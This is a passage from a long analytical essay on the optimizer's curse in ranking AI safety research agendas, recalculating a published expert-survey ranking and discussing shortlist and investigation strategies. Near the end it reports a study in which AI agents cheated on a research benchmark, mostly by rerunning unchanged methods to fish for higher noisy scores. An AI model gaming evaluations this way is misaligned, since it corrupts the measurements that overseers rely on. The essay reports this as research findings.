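Ranking by raw estimates is the same as setting λ̂ to zero. A prior with tails that are too long gives a λ̂ between zero and λ, so its error is never larger than that of the raw ranking. The correction does more harm than good only when λ̂ exceeds twice λ. The error from a prior with tails that are too short has no such limit. If the funder uses a normal prior, λ̂ keeps growing with x, and the loss can be infinite when the true tail is extremely long. This requires a power law in which at least half of the agendas above any given quality are also above four times that quality, so the loss is finite for most true priors.

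The two mistakes are so unequal because estimates as high as 600 and 500 practically never occur in a normal world, so mistakes about them there hardly matter. When such estimates do occur, using the power-law prior in a normal world means passing up 124 units, compared with about 100 for using the normal prior in a power-law world.

They recommend an exponential prior unless there is good evidence for another shape. They tested it in simulations that drew true values from each of the three distributions. In each case, a selector used each of the three as its prior, fitted to the top tenth of the data. The table shows the results for 100,000 options, where 100% means the selector did no better than it would have by ranking on raw estimates.

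| True values | Normal prior | Exponential prior | Power-law prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 15% | 92% |
| Exponential | 11% | 0% | 35% |
| Power law | 89% | 37% | 0% |

The exponential prior is never the worst choice, and it removes over 60% of the avoidable loss even in its least favorable case. Much of the loss in the other cases comes from the fitting, because the standard method finds parameters that describe the data well but produce poor rankings. With the best possible parameters, no prior lost more than about 16%. The noise in these simulations was tiny, averaging a fiftieth of the spread of true values in the normal case. A funder whose estimates have noise at least as large as the spread can rely on the direction of these results but not on the percentages.

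Kenney and colleagues' main real example is a list of 137,899 genetic variants, ranked by how strongly each is associated with type 2 diabetes. Most variants have almost no effect, so a normal prior fitted to the whole list has a very small spread. With that prior, variants with small, precisely measured effects rank ahead of variants with much larger but somewhat noisier effects. The variant with the largest estimated effect had strong evidence behind it, yet it ranked behind several with smaller effects even after they increased the prior variance more than fortyfold. They call that ranking extremely implausible, though nobody knows the true order. In a second dataset, on gene activity in breast tumors, the exponential prior and a widened normal prior both gave reasonable rankings.

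A funder can make the same mistake by estimating the spread from experience with comparable agendas. Most of those agendas were ordinary, so they provide little evidence of how rare outstanding ones are.

### The argument that the order is safe

Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum think long tails eliminate the problem for anyone who only wants the right order. One commenter argued that if true values have a thicker tail than errors, the best few options are far better than the rest, so a poor option would need an enormous error to rank among them, and such errors are very rare. The commenter called this a sketch and said unpublished simulations with other cost-effectiveness data supported it.

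*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* similarly concludes that, when errors are independent of the true value, hard selection is safe if they have short tails and risky if they have long ones. Kenney (2019) proves in *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* that, as a list grows, the ranking approaches the true order even with a wrong prior, provided that the prior's tail is not too short compared with that of the errors and the noise shrinks fast enough. A funder can't count on the noise shrinking, because adding agendas to a list does not make anyone better at assessing them.

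In a follow-up to the simulations of charitable programs, titotal started with 30 programs whose true values were normally distributed and whose errors were twice as spread out as those values. As titotal replaced the normal distribution with ones that had longer and longer tails, the overestimate of the top program shrank until the program's estimate roughly matched its true value. Skewing the distribution to the right made little difference because it hardly changed the shape at the top.

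This is good evidence about the overestimate, but every program in that test had the same noise, so ranking by raw estimates was already correct. The test therefore can't show whether long tails would stop speculative programs from displacing grounded ones.

titotal's other five experiments kept normal true values, and the overestimate was hard to get rid of. To cancel it, the evaluator had to underrate every program by an average of 350 lives per million dollars, when the best program truly saved only about 200. When the noise varied between programs, from 1 to 200, the winner's median estimate was 321 lives and its median true value 111. Splitting the money among the top few programs reduced the overestimate but usually saved fewer lives. It helped when one program was secretly ten times as noisy as the rest. Errors shared by every program reduced the overestimate and improved the choice.

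In the remaining experiment, reducing the noise in the estimates from 200 to 50 raised the true value of the top-ranked program from 85 lives per million dollars to 181. A funder with $100 million should therefore be willing to spend up to $53 million on better estimates. That amount would presumably be much lower if true values were long-tailed, because the best program would often stand out despite the noise.

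### When errors grow with the estimate

A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) made the long-tail argument that normal errors will hardly affect the best intervention's estimate if that intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean. The commenter expected errors to be normal because averages of many independent measurements usually are.

Neyman replied that nobody knows how large the standard deviation of those errors is, and that it might well be proportional to the effect being measured. The errors would then have the same kind of tail as the true values. The reader doubted this because a trial's error shrinks as its sample grows, and the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than average but not orders of magnitude noisier to measure.

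For a randomized trial, the reader is probably right. But someone assessing a research agenda has no sample and typically multiplies guesses, such as the size of the problem, the chance that the research succeeds and the chance that developers use the result. A mistake in any of these guesses changes the final figure by the same factor, so an agenda estimated at 600 tends to have about ten times the error of one estimated at 60.

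In *On priors*, Michael Dickens calculated corrected estimates with errors of this kind. One of his priors is a power law in which an eighth of the agendas above any given value are worth at least four times that value. If errors typically double or halve the true value, the correction reduces a high estimate to about 62% of its original size. If errors typically change the true value by about a quarter, the correction reduces the estimate to about 95%. These percentages are the same however high the estimate is.

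Applying the first fraction to A and the second to B reduces their estimates from 600 and 500 to about 372 and 474, so B ranks first. With fixed errors of 20 and 10, the same prior would have kept A first, at about 598 to B's 499. So a long tail preserves the ranking only if the errors don't grow with the estimates. titotal's model of existential threats also had power-law true values, but its errors were multiplicative, and the speculative threats still displaced the grounded ones.

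With proportional errors, the correction also depends on which long-tailed prior the funder chooses. Under a log-normal prior, the logarithms of the true values follow a bell curve. If the median true value is 20 and about two-thirds of agendas fall within a factor of 2.7 of it, fixed errors give corrected estimates of about 597 for A and 499 for B, much as under a power law. Proportional errors give about 234 for A and 436 for B, because the normal model now applies to the logarithms and the proportional penalty again grows with the estimate.

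Dickens weakly preferred the log-normal prior to a power law, partly because it produced more reasonable results. Under the power law, the calculation implied that $1 to AI safety was worth as much as about $94 quadrillion to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Dickens found that implausible, but admitted that choosing a prior on these grounds begs the question a bit. A funder who chose the tail this way would be letting their opinion of A decide its rank.

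### What is known about the tails

Data on citations and papers give some evidence about how long the tail is for research results. Daniel (2019), in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, cites one analysis in which a power law fit the distributions of both, but a log-normal or similar distribution fit about as well. Another study in the collection found that a pure power law was the single best fit for citations only in physics and astronomy. In other fields, the data either couldn't distinguish between several long-tailed distributions or ruled the power law out. Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, disputes that people differ enormously in how much good they do, although she later said she would now state some of her conclusions less strongly.

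Citations are also outcomes, whereas the prior describes expected benefits, so luck may explain part of the long tail in citations. The tail of true values could be much shorter, and nobody can observe it directly.

Hardly anything is known about the errors, but a funder with the individual assessors' figures can check whether disagreement grows with the estimate. If five assessors range from 40 to 80 on an agenda they put at 60, and from 400 to 800 on one they put at 600, their disagreement is proportional to the estimate. Long tails would then give the funder little reason to trust a high estimate for a conceptual agenda. If the range stays at about 40 units for both, the case for leaving A first at 600 is much stronger, unless the assessors share an error that grows with the estimate.

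## Recalculating a published ranking of safety research areas

Agendas A and B are invented. Testing the correction on a real ranking requires a score for each research area and some indication of how noisy that score is. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives each area's score and the number of people who rated it, which is enough for a rough correction.

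### The survey

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105, which the survey grouped into 20 categories. Each expert chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance rating was their agreement that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was their agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

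O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can't exceed 25. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. These are the top six, with most names shortened.

| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
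| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Deception evaluations | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Agent monitoring | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Latent capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |

Three of these areas matter most for the calculation. "Scaling patterns", ranked first, means forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. "Agent monitoring", ranked fourth, means building tools that track what AI agents do. "Latent capabilities", ranked sixth, means finding harmful abilities that a model hides or that nobody has tested for.

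Four of the top five areas and all of the bottom four had only three or four raters. Chance would produce this pattern, because an average of three ratings can easily land far above or below a larger group's average. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the sample is small and call their results directional.

### How noisy each score is

O'Brien and colleagues do not correct their scores for noise. The correction here is a new calculation from their full table.

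The recalculation estimates the score an area would get from a very large panel of similar experts, not the area's true value.

Suppose individual ratings of an area vary around the large panel's average with variance s². An average of n ratings then has an error variance of s²/n. If the importance average is off by a small amount, the promise score is off by that amount times the tractability average, T. If the tractability average is off, the promise score is off by that amount times the importance average, I. Adding the two variances gives

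noise variance ≈ s² × (T²/n_I + I²/n_T)

where n_I and n_T are the numbers of importance and tractability ratings.

A variance of 1 is a convenient starting point, with a typical rating about one point away from the average. For scaling patterns, the importance ratings contribute 4.25²/3, or 6.0, and the tractability ratings 5²/4, or 6.3, for a total variance of 12.3. The same formula gives 4.4 for agent monitoring and 2.3 for latent capabilities. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about 3.5 points for scaling patterns, 2.1 for agent monitoring and 1.5 for latent capabilities.

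The prior comes from the list itself. The 76 scores have a mean of 13.7 and a variance of 12.9. Subtracting the average noise variance of 5.1 leaves a variance of about 7.8 for real differences between the areas, or a standard deviation of about 2.8.

Areas with few ratings don't seem to be better or worse than the rest. The 28 areas with at most four ratings on each question have an average score of 13.6, and the other 48 average 13.7. Using one prior for every area would be a mistake if the two groups tended to differ in quality.

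### The corrected order

For scaling patterns, the weight is 7.8/(7.8 + 12.3), or 0.39. The correction reduces its score from 7.6 points above the mean to 2.9 points above, or 16.6. Agent monitoring has a weight of 0.64, so its score falls from 6.0 points above the mean to 3.9, and it now ranks first.

| Area | Published rank | Promise | Noise variance | Weight | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
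| Agent monitoring | 4 | 19.70 | 4.4 | 0.64 | 17.51 |
| Latent capabilities | 6 | 18.59 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 17.46 |
| Scaling patterns | 1 | 21.25 | 12.3 | 0.39 | 16.60 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 17.40 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 16.52 |
| Deception evaluations | 3 | 20.19 | 10.2 | 0.43 | 16.49 |
| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 20.22 | 13.5 | 0.36 | 16.05 |

CBRN evaluations, with three ratings on each question, drop from second place to about tenth. Evaluation methodology, with 14 ratings on one question and 15 on the other, climbs from fourteenth to fourth.

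Agent monitoring's new first place is uncertain. It leads latent capabilities by 0.05 points, which is effectively a tie. It leads scaling patterns by 0.9 points, but the difference between their large-panel scores still has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so agent monitoring has only about a 63% chance of being ahead. A funder who had already chosen scaling patterns would have no strong reason to regret it.

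O'Brien and colleagues' broader conclusion, that experts favor evaluating, monitoring and forecasting AI systems over theoretical work, holds up better than the survey's first-place ranking. After the correction, every area in the table above still involves evaluation, monitoring or forecasting, and the two leading areas had 9 and 16 raters.

The correction also treats small samples more sensibly than a minimum number of ratings does. The survey excludes areas with fewer than three ratings and counts the rest in full. The correction gives a score gradually more weight as ratings are added, so no single rating makes it trustworthy. For an area whose ratings average 4 on both questions, the weight would be about 0.33 with two ratings on each question, 0.42 with three, and 0.80 with sixteen.

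### How much the raters would have to disagree

The variance of 1 was only a starting point. A larger variance makes every score noisier. It also narrows the prior, because more of the variation in the list is then error.

| Variance of individual ratings (s²) | Scaling patterns | Agent monitoring | Latent capabilities | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 18.4 | Scaling patterns |
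| 0.79 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.7 | Agent monitoring |
| 1.00 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 | Agent monitoring, narrowly |
| 1.50 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.6 | Latent capabilities |

Scaling patterns falls behind agent monitoring once the variance exceeds about 0.41. Latent capabilities ranks first above about 1.07. At about 2.5, noise would account for all the variation in the list, and the correction would move every area to the mean.

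O'Brien and colleagues report variances for the five areas where raters agreed most and the ten where they disagreed most. Averaged over the two questions, the variances range from 0.29 for latent capabilities to 2.80 for building verifiable AI architectures, and both thresholds are within that range. The five lowest are between 0.29 and 0.47, so 0.41 would be an unusually low variance for an area in this survey. However, both lists exclude areas with fewer than five raters on either question, so they provide no direct information about scaling patterns.

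Areas with high average ratings tend to have low variances because the scale stops at 5, which leaves enthusiastic raters little room to differ. Agent monitoring and latent capabilities are both among the five areas with the most agreement. If the funder uses their reported variances and keeps the same prior, the corrected scores are about 18.4 for agent monitoring and 18.2 for latent capabilities. Scaling patterns ranks above both if the variance among its own potential raters is below about 0.37, which would require experts to agree about it as closely as they agree about the least controversial areas in the survey.

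*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later ranking, asked a different panel of 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of 68 AI security projects, also from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 0.89, a variance of about 0.79. With that variance, agent monitoring ranks first, by a comfortable 0.7 over scaling patterns and by about 0.3 over latent capabilities. But the variances for individual projects ranged from 0.25 to 1.80 (standard deviations of 0.50 to 1.34), so individual areas could still be on either side of the thresholds.

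We can also estimate the noise without individual ratings. If thinly rated areas really differ from each other about as much as the others do, any extra variation in their scores must be noise. The 28 thinly rated areas have a score variance of about 20, and the other 48 have a variance of about 9. The noise formula converts that gap into a rating variance of about 3.2. That can't be right, because it is above the level at which all the areas would be equally good. But the estimate could easily be off by 1.6, and even a rating variance of 1.6 would put latent capabilities first. The calculation is rough, and the thinly rated areas may really vary more, but it makes me doubt that the noise is small enough to keep scaling patterns in first place.

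The formula may understate the noise in one way and overstate it in another. It treats errors in importance and tractability as independent, but an expert who is enthusiastic about an area may rate it too high on both. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the noise would be about 50% larger, and agent monitoring would take first place at a variance of about 0.27 instead of 0.41. The formula also assigns more noise to areas with higher ratings, and those ratings may themselves be too high. If it used the survey-wide averages for importance and tractability instead of each area's own ratings, agent monitoring would take first place at about 0.62 and latent capabilities at about 1.4. With a variance of 1, scaling patterns loses first place in both cases, to latent capabilities if the errors are correlated and to agent monitoring if the formula uses the survey-wide averages.

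### Three raters who agreed

A funder with the individual ratings would make a serious mistake by using the variance for scaling patterns alone, instead of one figure for the whole survey, to correct that area's score.

Three people, the fewest the survey allows, rated the importance of Scaling patterns, and all of them gave it a 5. Those ratings have zero variance, so their average would appear to have no noise. The four tractability ratings add up to 17, which allows three combinations. If they were 5, 4, 4 and 4, their variance is 0.25, and the total noise variance falls from 12.3 to about 1.6. The weight then rises to 0.83 and the corrected score to about 20.0, which puts Scaling patterns back in first place.

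Three experts can give an area the same rating even when experts as a whole disagree about it. Suppose 70% of experts would give an area a 5, 20% would give it a 4 and 10% would give it a 3. The true average is 4.6 and the variance is 0.44. Three randomly chosen experts would all give it a 5 about a third of the time.

Eight areas in the survey had exactly three importance ratings. Two of them, scaling patterns and "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", got three 5s. They belong to the same category, so the same three people probably rated both.

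If the three raters' average for an area's importance is a perfect 5 and differs from a large panel's, it is too high, because no panel could give more than 5.

One more rating could have changed the published order. If a fourth person had given scaling patterns a 4 for importance, its average would have been 4.75 and its promise score 20.19, slightly below the 20.22 for CBRN evaluations. If a tenth person had given agent monitoring a 4, its score would have fallen by only about 0.3.

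The funder can avoid this problem by pooling the variance over many areas and trying different values for the pooled figure to see which ones change the ranking. An area's own variance is more useful when the area has many raters, as latent capabilities does, but even then it is safer to move that variance part of the way toward the pooled figure.

### The noisy scores are not the conceptual ones

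In this survey, the noisiest scores near the top mostly belong to empirical areas, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Those areas had three or four raters each. People usually worry instead that conceptual agendas have the noisiest estimates and so gain most from the optimizer's curse.

Conceptual areas had more raters and lower scores. Embedded agency, which studies how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, had 11 raters and came 59th with a score of 10.96. Decision theory had 10 raters and came 53rd with 11.84. Both scores are below the mean, so with a rating variance of 1 the correction raises them to about 11.5 and 12.3, but neither area moves up in the ranking. All six areas in the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety had at least ten ratings on each question and scored below the mean.

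The pattern has exceptions. Four areas on the theory of deep learning had only three raters each, and three of these areas finished at the bottom of the ranking. Their scores are noisy too, but a low noisy score doesn't mislead a funder who is looking for the best area.

There is some evidence that individual experts disagree more about theory. Building verifiable AI architectures had the highest variance of all the areas reported, and causal incentives, another theoretical area, was also among the ten highest. But four of those ten were areas of hardware security, such as protecting datacenters, so high disagreement isn't limited to conceptual work. Having more raters can also offset greater disagreement. With 12 raters and their reported variances, the score for verifiable architectures has a noise variance of about 6.2, half the figure for scaling patterns when the raters of scaling patterns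 have a variance of 1.

So a funder who applied a standard discount to conceptual areas would lower scores that were already far from the top and leave the top scores, which came from few raters, unchanged. The number of raters is a much better guide here to which scores need the largest correction.

### Errors that the number of raters does not show

The low scores for conceptual work could still be wrong. Tractability is based on measurable progress within two years on $10 million, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts long-term research at a disadvantage. A funder who can wait twenty years needs a different definition, so agreement among eleven raters using this one doesn't show that the scores are right for that funder. Still, changing the importance ratings alone would not put embedded agency first, because with its tractability average of 3.09, even a unanimous 5 for importance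 would have given it a score of only about 15.5.

The survey's raters also chose whether to take part. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten did. They started with researchers who had written well-known papers in each area, so many of the people rating an area may work on it. The survey was anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favored their own field. If people who run evaluations are more optimistic about their work than theorists are about theirs, the ranking favors evaluations.

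CBRN, deception and cyber evaluations ranked second, third and fifth, and all three belong to one category. Each had three or four raters, probably much the same people. One generous rater among them would have raised all three scores, so their high ranks are not three independent pieces of evidence for funding evaluations as a category.

If everyone who rates an area tends to err in the same direction, typically by 0.3 points on each question, on top of a rating variance of 1, the corrected scores fall to about 15.5 for scaling patterns, 16.1 for agent monitoring and 16.0 for latent capabilities. Agent monitoring still ranks first, but all three scores are closer to the mean and to one another.

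The ratings are also old. The experts answered before or during the spread of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, and O'Brien and colleagues note that new safety problems had emerged by the time they published. An area's importance, or the value of spending another $10 million on it, may have changed a lot since then.

### Newer rankings

No newer survey seems to score the same areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects points on which researchers broadly agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on far more experts (272), but they judged how serious different risks are, not how much research could reduce them. A funder would need a separate estimate of tractability to rank research areas from those judgments.

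In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 58 attendees of a 2026 summit each chose up to three broad fields that they thought most needed more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, behind fields such as advocacy and policy. The survey compares technical research with other kinds of work, so it doesn't help a funder choose among research agendas. A commenter objected that the organizers had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster. If so, the responses would have a shared source of error.

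The ranking by Gekker and colleagues is the closest successor, although it covers AI security and includes policy projects. It ranks separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and noise affects the top place in each ranking differently.

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted the scale from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI came first with an average of 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies, at 46.75. If one participant changed a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by at least 6.4 points, which would have been enough to lift the tenth project to fifth. The ratings for the leading projects vary by similar amounts, so if similar numbers of people rated each one, the noise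 in their averages is roughly equal. The correction would then lower the scores without giving a reason to prefer another project.

The cost-effectiveness ranking is more vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues divided each project's average importance by the effort it would take and by one plus the number of existing efforts. A public hub of AI security resources ranked first with a score of 2.29, and protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked second with 1.74.

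The hub had an average importance of only 8.75, with a standard deviation of 27.8. With at most 14 raters, those figures are possible only if exactly one rater gave the hub a 5. If that rater had given it a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen to about 0.6 or less, and it would have ranked sixth at best.

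## Deciding whether to rank by corrected estimate at all

Recalculating a ranking helps only if the corrected estimate is the right quantity to rank by. It is the right quantity for a funder who makes a single choice now and wants the largest expected benefit. If the assumptions about the prior and the noise are correct, no other rule does better on average.

The same rule works for choosing several agendas, provided that they cost the same and their total benefit is the sum of their separate benefits. In *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, Coey and Hung (2022) study this case for companies that pick the best of many online experiments. They prove that on long lists, halving the error in the prior cuts the resulting loss to about a quarter, because a slightly wrong prior swaps only options near the cutoff, which are worth nearly the same. They checked this with priors fitted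 to 4,677 experiments and known noise levels. A funder who has a few dozen agendas and must guess the noise levels faces much larger errors.

Some funders have other aims, such as identifying the truly best agendas, having a good chance of clearing a high bar, or getting information before they commit. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the first two aims don't change the order. Gu and Koenker (2021) prove in *Invidious Comparisons* that, under equal noise, ranking by posterior mean (the corrected estimate) selects the same options as ranking by the chance of belonging to the true top group. The two rankings can differ when the noise is unequal.

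### Listing the truly best agendas

If a funder wants to identify the best tenth of all agendas and regards every wrong inclusion as equally bad, then including an agenda that narrowly misses the true top tenth is as bad as including a worthless one.

Henderson and Newton (2015) show in *Making the cut* that ranking by raw estimates puts too many noisy options on a shortlist, while ranking by posterior means puts too many precise ones on it. In each simulation, they selected the top tenth of ten million options, with noise that varied slightly between options in some runs and greatly in others. The methods differed more as the noise became more uneven.

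Their alternative ranks options by r-value. The funder picks a list length, such as the top 10%, and calculates each agenda's chance of truly belonging in that group. The 10% of agendas with the highest chances make the list. The funder repeats this for every list length, and an agenda's r-value is the shortest list it makes. An agenda with an r-value of 0.02 makes a list of the top 2% but no shorter one. Henderson and Newton prove that, in the normal model, this ranking gives the largest expected overlap between the reported list and the true one at every length.

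In the normal model, an agenda makes the list if

corrected estimate + u × remaining standard deviation ≥ true value at the cutoff

The remaining standard deviation measures the uncertainty about an agenda's true value after the correction. The funder uses the same number u for every agenda and sets it so that the list has the right length. Because u is positive here, an agenda with more remaining uncertainty gets a larger bonus.

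The earlier pool has 10,000 conceptual agendas with a noise of 20 and 10,000 empirical ones with a noise of 10, all with the usual prior (mean 20, spread 10). The true top tenth starts at about 32.8 and contains about 1,000 agendas of each kind. For a list of 2,000, u is about 0.69, so conceptual agendas get a bonus of about 6.2 and empirical ones about 4.9. A conceptual agenda therefore needs a corrected estimate of at least 26.6 to make the list, and an empirical one needs at least 27.9.

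| Ranked by | Conceptual agendas listed | Empirical agendas listed | Share of the list truly in the top tenth | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,500 | 500 | 34% | 28.9 |
| Corrected estimate | 500 | 1,500 | 39% | 30.5 |
| r-value | 690 | 1,310 | 39% | 30.5 |

Ranking by r-value brings the mix of agendas closer to the true one, but it finds only about five more of the 2,000 best than ranking by corrected estimate does. Using either method instead of the original estimates matters far more than which of the two is used.

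Ranking by posterior mean and ranking by r-value can place the same option far apart. Henderson and Newton ranked 461 professional basketball players by underlying free-throw ability. Mike Muscala made all 14 of his attempts, which tied him for first by raw percentage. He ranked 34th by posterior mean and 8th by r-value. Kevin Durant, who made 703 of 805, ranked 45th by raw percentage, 13th by posterior mean and 22nd by r-value. A team that needs one reliable shooter should use the posterior mean, but a scout listing players who may be among the very best has reason to include Muscala.

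The r-value still had an advantage in simulations where Henderson and Newton had to estimate the prior from the data. The advantage shrank when the true values had much longer tails than the normal prior they assumed, and the values of research agendas could easily have such tails.

Gu and Koenker show that a poorly chosen aim can do more damage. In one example, 85% of options are worth −1, 10% are worth 0.5 and 5% are worth 5, and the noise in the estimates varies widely. Ranking options by their chance of being worth more than zero found 39% of those worth 5, while ranking by their chance of being worth 5 found 69%. A funder who asks how sure the assessors are that an agenda helps at all is using the first method, and will tend to pick modest agendas with precise estimates.

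They are also pessimistic about such lists in general. When the noise is as large as the spread of true values, slightly more than half of the options selected as the top tenth don't belong there, even if the selector knows the prior exactly. They suggest limiting the expected share of wrong inclusions, which can make the list much shorter than planned. In their example with normal distributions, this limit also reduced the disagreement between the two rankings.

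### Clearing a high bar

If a larger foundation will take over any agenda truly worth more than 50, and the funder cares only about finding one, the funder should rank agendas by their chance of exceeding 50.

In the running example, with estimates of 60 for A and 50 for B, this aim makes little difference. A's value remains more uncertain than B's, but its corrected estimate is 28, well below B's 35. As a result, A is more likely than B to exceed a given level only if that level is above about 61, and the chance that A exceeds 61 is about 1 in 10,000.

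Suppose instead that the assessors put A at 80, with the noise still 20 for A and 10 for B. A's corrected estimate is then 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 32. The remaining standard deviations come from

√(τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²))

which gives 8.9 for A and 7.1 for B. To compare their chances of exceeding a level t, the funder measures how many remaining standard deviations t is above each corrected estimate. The chances are equal when

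(t − 32)/8.9 = (t − 35)/7.1

which puts t at about 46. B is likelier to exceed any level below that, and A any level above it.

| Level to exceed | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19% | 24% |
| 45 | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 55 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 0.09% | 0.02% |

With a bar of 50, the funder should choose A, giving up 3 units of expected benefit to raise the chance of success by half a percentage point. Few funders want that trade. These small chances also depend heavily on the tail of the prior, which is the part the funder knows least about.

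Many people who say they want a breakthrough are talking about outcomes, not true values. If partial progress on a problem is worthless, the assessors should count it as zero when they estimate each agenda's expected benefit. The true value then already reflects the preference for a breakthrough, and the funder can rank by corrected estimate as usual. If the funder instead ranked by the chance of a high true value, it would count that preference twice.

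### Learning before committing

A funder who can investigate one agenda before choosing should not automatically investigate the one that ranks first. Suppose A is still at 80, and an investigation would reveal an agenda's true value exactly. Without an investigation, the funder picks B and expects a value of 35.

Investigating A changes the choice only if A turns out to be worth more than 35. The chance of this is about 37%, and when it happens, A's value exceeds 35 by about 6.1 on average. The investigation is therefore worth 0.37 × 6.1, or about 2.3.

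Investigating B changes the choice only if B turns out to be worth less than 32, since the funder would then switch to A. The chance of this is about 34%, and the switch gains about 4.7 on average, so the investigation is worth about 1.6. Both figures come from the same formula:

value of investigating = s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = gap/s

Here s is the agenda's remaining standard deviation, and the gap is the difference between the corrected estimates, which is 3. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the chance of a value above z.

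So B is the better choice today, but A is better to investigate if both investigations cost the same. If benefit is proportional to money, the funder should be willing to spend up to about 6% of the budget to find A's true value and about 4% to find B's. With A back at 60, the figures fall to about 1.1 units for A and 0.6 for B, because investigating is less likely to change the choice.

Economists have studied this kind of search since 1979, when Martin Weitzman introduced Pandora's box problem. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, retell his example. One box contains either 55 or 100, with equal probability, and costs 15 to open. Another has a 20% chance of containing 240, is otherwise empty, and costs 20 to open. The searcher must open a box before taking the prize inside.

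The second box has a lower average prize, a higher cost and more risk, but the searcher should open it first. If it contains 240, the searcher stops, and if it is empty, the searcher opens the other box. This plan earns 78 on average. Starting with the safer box earns only 75, because the searcher would then open the second box whatever the first contained.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, the sure prize that would make opening the box just worth its cost. The values here are 70 and 140, and the searcher opens the box with the higher value first. A funder's problem differs slightly because the funder can back an agenda without investigating it. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the best plan is then computationally hard to find for a long list, although good approximations exist. If investigation comes in stages and the searcher must finish them before taking a prize, a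 version of Weitzman's rule is optimal again. The searcher updates the reservation values after each stage and continues with whichever option has the highest.

### What a cheap trial can reveal

Real investigations don't reveal true values exactly. With A still at 80, a trial of A that gave a new independent estimate with a noise of 20, the same as the old one, would be worth only about 0.4 instead of 2.3. With a noise of 10, it would be worth about 1.2. A trial of B with a noise of 5 would be worth about 1.1, so a trial of A would need a noise below about 10.6 to be worth more.

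Trials of measurable problems have become very cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Testing each method involved training a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the processor, while the human researchers in the study received $150 an hour. For all seven failures on which humans proposed ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

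Chen and colleagues point out that the optimizer's curse inflates the agents' winning scores, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They therefore retested the chosen methods with an audit that had played no part in the selection, and the methods still beat the untrained models on almost every failure. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score.

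These trials show which training method works on a given benchmark. A funder comparing agendas also needs to know how much the benchmark matters for future AI systems, and a half-hour experiment provides little evidence about that. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies and warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even an empirical trial can therefore leave a lot of noise in the estimate of an agenda's true value.

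A cheap trial is harder to design for a conceptual agenda. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. AI agents doing such tasks could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. If a funder paid agents to develop A for a week and then asked the original panel to read the results, the new estimate might repeat the old one's mistakes, and the funder would learn less from the trial than its stated noise suggests.

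A funder could instead pay skeptical specialists to look for a fatal flaw in A's main argument. This is worth doing only if A would overtake B when they find no flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they find a flaw that lowers A to 22. For A's average to stay at 32, A must rise to 34.5 if they find none. B, at 35, remains the better choice either way, so the check has no value for this decision. If the chance of finding a flaw were 30%, finding none would raise A to about 36.3, and the check would raise the expected value of the funder's choice by about 0.9.

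A funder may therefore gain the most from understanding conceptual agendas but learn the least about them from cheap trials. The funder should compare the value of what each trial could reveal, not the 2.3 and 1.6 that perfect information would be worth.

### Does the correction favor what is easy to assess?

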